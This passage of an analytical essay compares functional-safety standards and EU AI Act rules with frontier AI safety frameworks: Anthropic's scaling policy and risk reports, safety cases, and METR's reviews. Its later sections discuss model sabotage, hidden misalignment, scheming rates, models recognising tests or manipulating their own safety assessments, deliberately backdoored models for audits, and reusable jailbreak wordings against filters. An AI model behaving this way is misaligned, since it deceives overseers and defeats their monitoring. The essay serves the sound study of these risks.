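Harmonised standards are meant to make these duties more concrete. They are European standards that the Commission has formally recognized for a particular law. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list and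 from 2 August 2028 to safety components and other AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, therefore, none of them yet binds the makers of the lift or the hiring software.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider can't avoid the definition by calling a dangerous function a convenience. A network that predicts which floor needs the lift next would normally be excluded, but one that holds the doors open is covered because its intended purpose is to prevent injury.

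Another rule could discourage improvements. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before its deadline, further units of the same model are exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly. Suppose the maker of the lift detector later discovers that it misses some wheelchair users. Retraining the network might count as a significant change and bring the full set of duties, while leaving the fault alone would not. Other product safety law still requires the lift to be safe, but losing the exemption would make the repair more expensive.

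Who judges compliance depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Most providers of systems on the Act's own list assess their own systems, with biometric systems as the main exception. For regulated products, the assessment follows the product's existing law, and outside assessors, known as notified bodies, examine the AI requirements together with the rest of the product. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by using harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Late standards therefore leave more work for the notified bodies, which will have to judge each provider's own reasons for claiming that its system complies.

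Cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery are largely outside this system. They are in a separate part of the Act's annex, so the high-risk duties don't apply to them directly, and lawmakers have to bring the requirements into each sector's own rules. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, still lists aviation equipment and machinery among the products with the August 2028 deadline. For aviation, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces seven new paragraphs that oblige the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components.

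### Machinery and self-evolving safety components

The warehouse robot is a machine, so it falls mainly under machinery law. As Adler and Klaes point out, the current Machinery Directive requires only that a software fault should not lead to a hazardous situation. Harmonised standards explain how to achieve this for conventional programs, often using SILs, but not for learned ones. A manufacturer can still show that a learned program complies, but has no harmonised standard to follow in doing so.

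The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as similar systems built into a machine. The manufacturer can't substitute its own assessment. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow data about safety decisions to be recorded, and let people correct the machine at any time.

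The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the warehouse. It is less clear whether it covers the robot's person detector, which learned its behaviour from data but stops changing before delivery. If it covers only networks that keep learning, the strictest assessment would apply mainly to components that TR 5469 already advises against, since its scheme allows continued learning only in isolation from the safety function. The detector would be exempt, although a frozen network can also miss people. A broader reading would protect the people in the aisle better, because the detector's opaque behaviour and dependence on data still make it hard to assess after training ends.

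The answer also affects which AI requirements apply later. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's duties, including quality management and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028. But a safety component is high-risk by this route only if the product needs an outside assessment. If the detector isn't "self-evolving", and nothing else about the robot requires assessment by a notified body, the new requirements may not apply to it.

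The SIL is still needed alongside the "self-evolving" category and the high-risk class, because the robot's maker has to decide how dependable the stop must be. The maker can apply IEC 62061 to the brake circuit and follow its measures for the resulting level. For the detector, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation, although its essential safety requirements apply in full. Manufacturers may temporarily use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once those are available. ISO/IEC TS 22440, once finished, could help with the technical work, but an international specification doesn't by itself bring a presumption of compliance. Until harmonised standards exist, the maker has to justify the detector's miss rate, training data and tests for this robot, and a notified body that examines it has to decide whether the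 reasons are good enough.

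## Safeguard levels and safety cases for frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Unlike the robot's person detector, which has one task, they may write software, answer medical questions or run experiments, depending on who uses them. Their developers worry most about hazards such as a user seeking help with a biological weapon or a model sabotaging the work people give it. No standard like IEC 61508 covers these hazards, so companies have written their own rules. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began with levels and has since replaced most of them with arguments.

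### AI Safety Levels as first designed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Models with early signs of dangerous capabilities were at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level came with a list of security measures and limits on release. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of stronger models if it could not implement the next level's measures in time.

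Like a SIL table, this scheme pairs grades with measures, but the grades have a different basis. A SIL depends on the risk that a safety function has to reduce, so the robot's developers could lower it by adding a bumper and reducing the robot's speed. An ASL depended on what a model could do in tests. Filtering a model's answers could not lower its ASL, because the model itself would be just as capable. Developers would have to remove the capability, for instance by leaving texts on dangerous subjects out of the training data.

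Unlike a SIL, an ASL also had no failure limit. ASL-3 did not state how many dangerous requests could get past the safeguards. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had the listed measures but had no number to judge their effect against. Assessors of conventional software are in much the same position, but their tables come from decades of experience, whereas Anthropic wrote its lists before any of its models had reached ASL-3.

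The numbers in the early policy governed capability testing, such as a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped this figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

### From fixed lists to a strong argument

The levels gave way to arguments over several revisions:

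| Revision | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASLs now graded safeguards only, where they had also graded models. The company had to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. |
| March 2025 | It gave up its commitment to define the tests for the next level early, since capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. |
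| February 2026 | It rewrote the policy around arguments and stopped listing required controls for future capabilities. |

Deciding whether a model had reached a threshold had also become harder. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although tests had not shown that it did. It later took a similar approach to sabotage, as it explained in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had committed to writing such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of capability. An analyst who cannot decide between SIL 1 and SIL 2 can likewise choose SIL 2. But this caution works only if the developer knows which stricter safeguards to add.

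Anthropic found a list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities. Its policy, at version 3.4 since July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" about the risk. For known weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against theft, along with either restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse. But it allows other measures, as the goal-based rule about the cliff edge does.

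The rewrite also weakened the commitment to stop. Anthropic now presents the strong argument as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It reasons that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticized the company for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

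A company can be free to choose how it shows that a system is safe and still face fixed consequences if it fails to show it. Britain's offshore regulations, for example, let companies choose the method but still required approval. Anthropic's reason for dropping lists concerns the limits of present knowledge, and its reason for dropping the unconditional commitment concerns competitors, so someone could accept either reason and reject the other.

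### Thresholds and judgement at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine thresholds with judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High, the model's safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

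The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal body decides whether it shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends how well to protect the model's weights (its learned values) from theft. In both frameworks, the developer must provide an explanation when a model reaches a threshold, and people inside the company judge whether that explanation is good enough.

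The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it helps a developer show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are separate from the rules for high-risk systems. For the most capable models, signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define their own risk tiers and leave a safety margin. They then send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve the same purpose as the safety performance indicators that Adler and Klaes attach to a robot's safety argument. But the Code sets no common failure rate, so two developers could accept different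 levels of risk.

### The case for frontier safety cases

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and separately Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers write safety cases for frontier models. One reason is that nobody specifies a model's abilities in advance. As Lee and colleagues explain, developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. A committee cannot list the right measures for an ability nobody has seen, but once developers find the ability, the committee can require them to explain why they believe people are safe from it.

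A safety case also combines different kinds of evidence. Clymer and colleagues distinguish several arguments that a developer might make, including that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that monitoring and restrictions would prevent one (control), and that the model would not try (trustworthiness). A weak model may need only the inability argument. As models improve, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to rely more on the others. Under Anthropic's policy, the case about sabotage may at first rely heavily on limited capabilities but will later need evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour.

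Both groups of authors also cite the use of safety cases in established industries as support. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept the aim but argue that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the method. If they are right, the record of safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft gives little support to the new ones.

Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases start too late. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Frontier safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with tests as one part of the evidence. For a frontier model, the corresponding decisions include what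 to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, test evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between for a reviewer to examine. Even if the model failed every hacking task it was given, the developer would still have to argue that these tasks were at least as easy as a real attack and that the testers had brought out the model's full ability.

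Clymer and colleagues propose turning accepted arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to allow flexible reasoning about a particular system, and that turning them into rules defeats that purpose. This is a good objection to standardizing today's arguments, which few people have tested. But it goes too far as a general principle, because a standard can preserve an argument that has worked many times so that each developer doesn't have to repeat it. Feakins and colleagues themselves compare frontier safeguard levels to SILs and suggest that equivalent industry standards for particular hazards could be useful, despite long-standing reservations about SILs.

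In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the evaluation group METR thinks the evidence has to come before standards or audits. Cotra expects that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards but finds companies' present claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass that test. Cotra wants outside investigators to develop hypotheses about risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. A safety case could include such evidence but could not replace it, however well organized the case was.

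### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt to make such arguments about real models. The first was a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the models the company had released by that summer. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Under its present policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months.

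The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that nobody has found and that appears only in some contexts | Low |
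| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The analysis of threats | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

This has the structure of a safety case, and a reader can see which claims matter most. Claim 6 is the weakest. Even a SIL 1 function that acts on demand has to work more than 90% of the time, and "somewhat likely" suggests a much lower rate. If a model did have pervasive hidden misalignment, the safeguards might well fail, so the argument depends heavily on claims 1 and 3.

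Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The evidence about training answers part of the complaint from Feakins and colleagues, because it covers more than the finished model's behavior. Each line alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

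Together they support the conclusion less strongly if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts from even odds, and that each "unlikely" alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" to 35%. Four independent lines would lower it to 1.8%. But if Anthropic judged its earlier models by similar assessments, a flaw in the method would weaken two lines at once. If the experience with earlier models added nothing new, the probability would be 6.8%, nearly four times as high. The same problem arises when the robot's camera and scanner miss the same people.

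*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, reports that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A shutdown system that did not work for eleven months out of three years would fail on 31% of randomly timed demands, about three times the upper limit for SIL 1. Calculating such a figure for the classifier gap would require data on how much traffic it affected and whether anyone exploited it. The gap is still an ordinary systematic failure, which engineers would try to catch by regularly testing the installed system.

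### METR's review of the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In March, METR (2026) found weaknesses in the reasoning of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases, METR also reviewed a revised version. External criticism can therefore improve an argument even when the reviewer cannot stop a release.

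In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

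The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion without accepting most of the argument for it. The conclusion may be enough for decisions about the July 2026 models, but the method matters more for later models, because better capabilities will weaken the evidence that persuaded METR. A monitor's silence when there is nothing to detect is poor evidence that it works, so someone has to test it with examples of the behavior it should catch.

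Researchers can similarly train a model in secret to misbehave and ask auditors to find the fault. If the auditors found all of 29 such faults, the result would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that they find at least 90% of faults of that kind. It would be weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, which may be harder to recognize. Anthropic's policy already includes plans for adversarial tests of the company's auditing methods.

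The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But examples missing from the public version of the risk report lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring, so the public had a more favorable view of it than the reviewers did.

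METR had much more access when it studied automated research, and its study shows how hard it is to grade a capability. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI research plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. If progress normally equals a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling its speed means an 81-fold increase each year. Anthropic revised this definition in July and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define precisely.

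METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders can hardly settle whether they had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can therefore take as much judgement as assessing the safety argument that the threshold triggers.

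### Where functional safety helps and where it does not

A failure limit is least useful against deliberate misuse. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000. For a shutdown system that acts on demand, that rate would be at the strict end of SIL 3. But an attacker who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse or share it. The filter may then miss nearly every request of that kind, so its average miss rate over ordinary users no longer describes the risk.

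Levels can still help if they are based on the attacker's capability instead of the failure rate. Anthropic's policy refers to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades the security of model weights by how capable an attacker it can withstand. For its stricter thresholds, the policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level SL4. A company can test whether its security meets a given level by hiring skilled attackers, although their failure would not prove that all others would fail.

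Ordinary use also lacks a stable operational profile. The robot's developers can count how often people cross an aisle, but a frontier model's users invent new tasks every day. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is about the minimum for a SIL 1 function. But those percentages come from a set of tests, and nobody knows how often real users create the situations in which the model schemes.

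Unlike a relay, a model may also recognize that it is being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment. Models can contribute to the assessment itself. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Anthropic's policy warns that future models may do much of the research behind such assessments and be able to manipulate it. In functional safety, an assessor may have to consider an engineer's bias, but the component under assessment does not help write its own safety case.

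The usual rules for accepting risk are also hard to apply to very severe harm. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and they propose reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a remedy. This doesn't solve the problem, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Someone first has to decide how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, and a developer that stands to profit from the release is badly placed to decide that for everyone else. The industry also can't rely on fixing faults after accidents, as aviation has done, if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

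Much of the engineering discipline does carry over. Designers can try to remove a hazard before adding protection against it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They can keep a hazard log that includes lesser harms, since a model that deceives a user over a small matter may reveal a fault that later becomes catastrophic. They can also tie each piece of evidence to a known version of the model. Lee and colleagues warn that companies often build products on another supplier's model, which the supplier may change without notice. The product's safety case may then describe a version of the model that is no longer in use.

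Frontier AI developers also use independent assessment, but they have not yet gone as far as SIL 4, which requires the assessor to come from a separate organisation. Anthropic requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. However, a trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make that decision for its own models.
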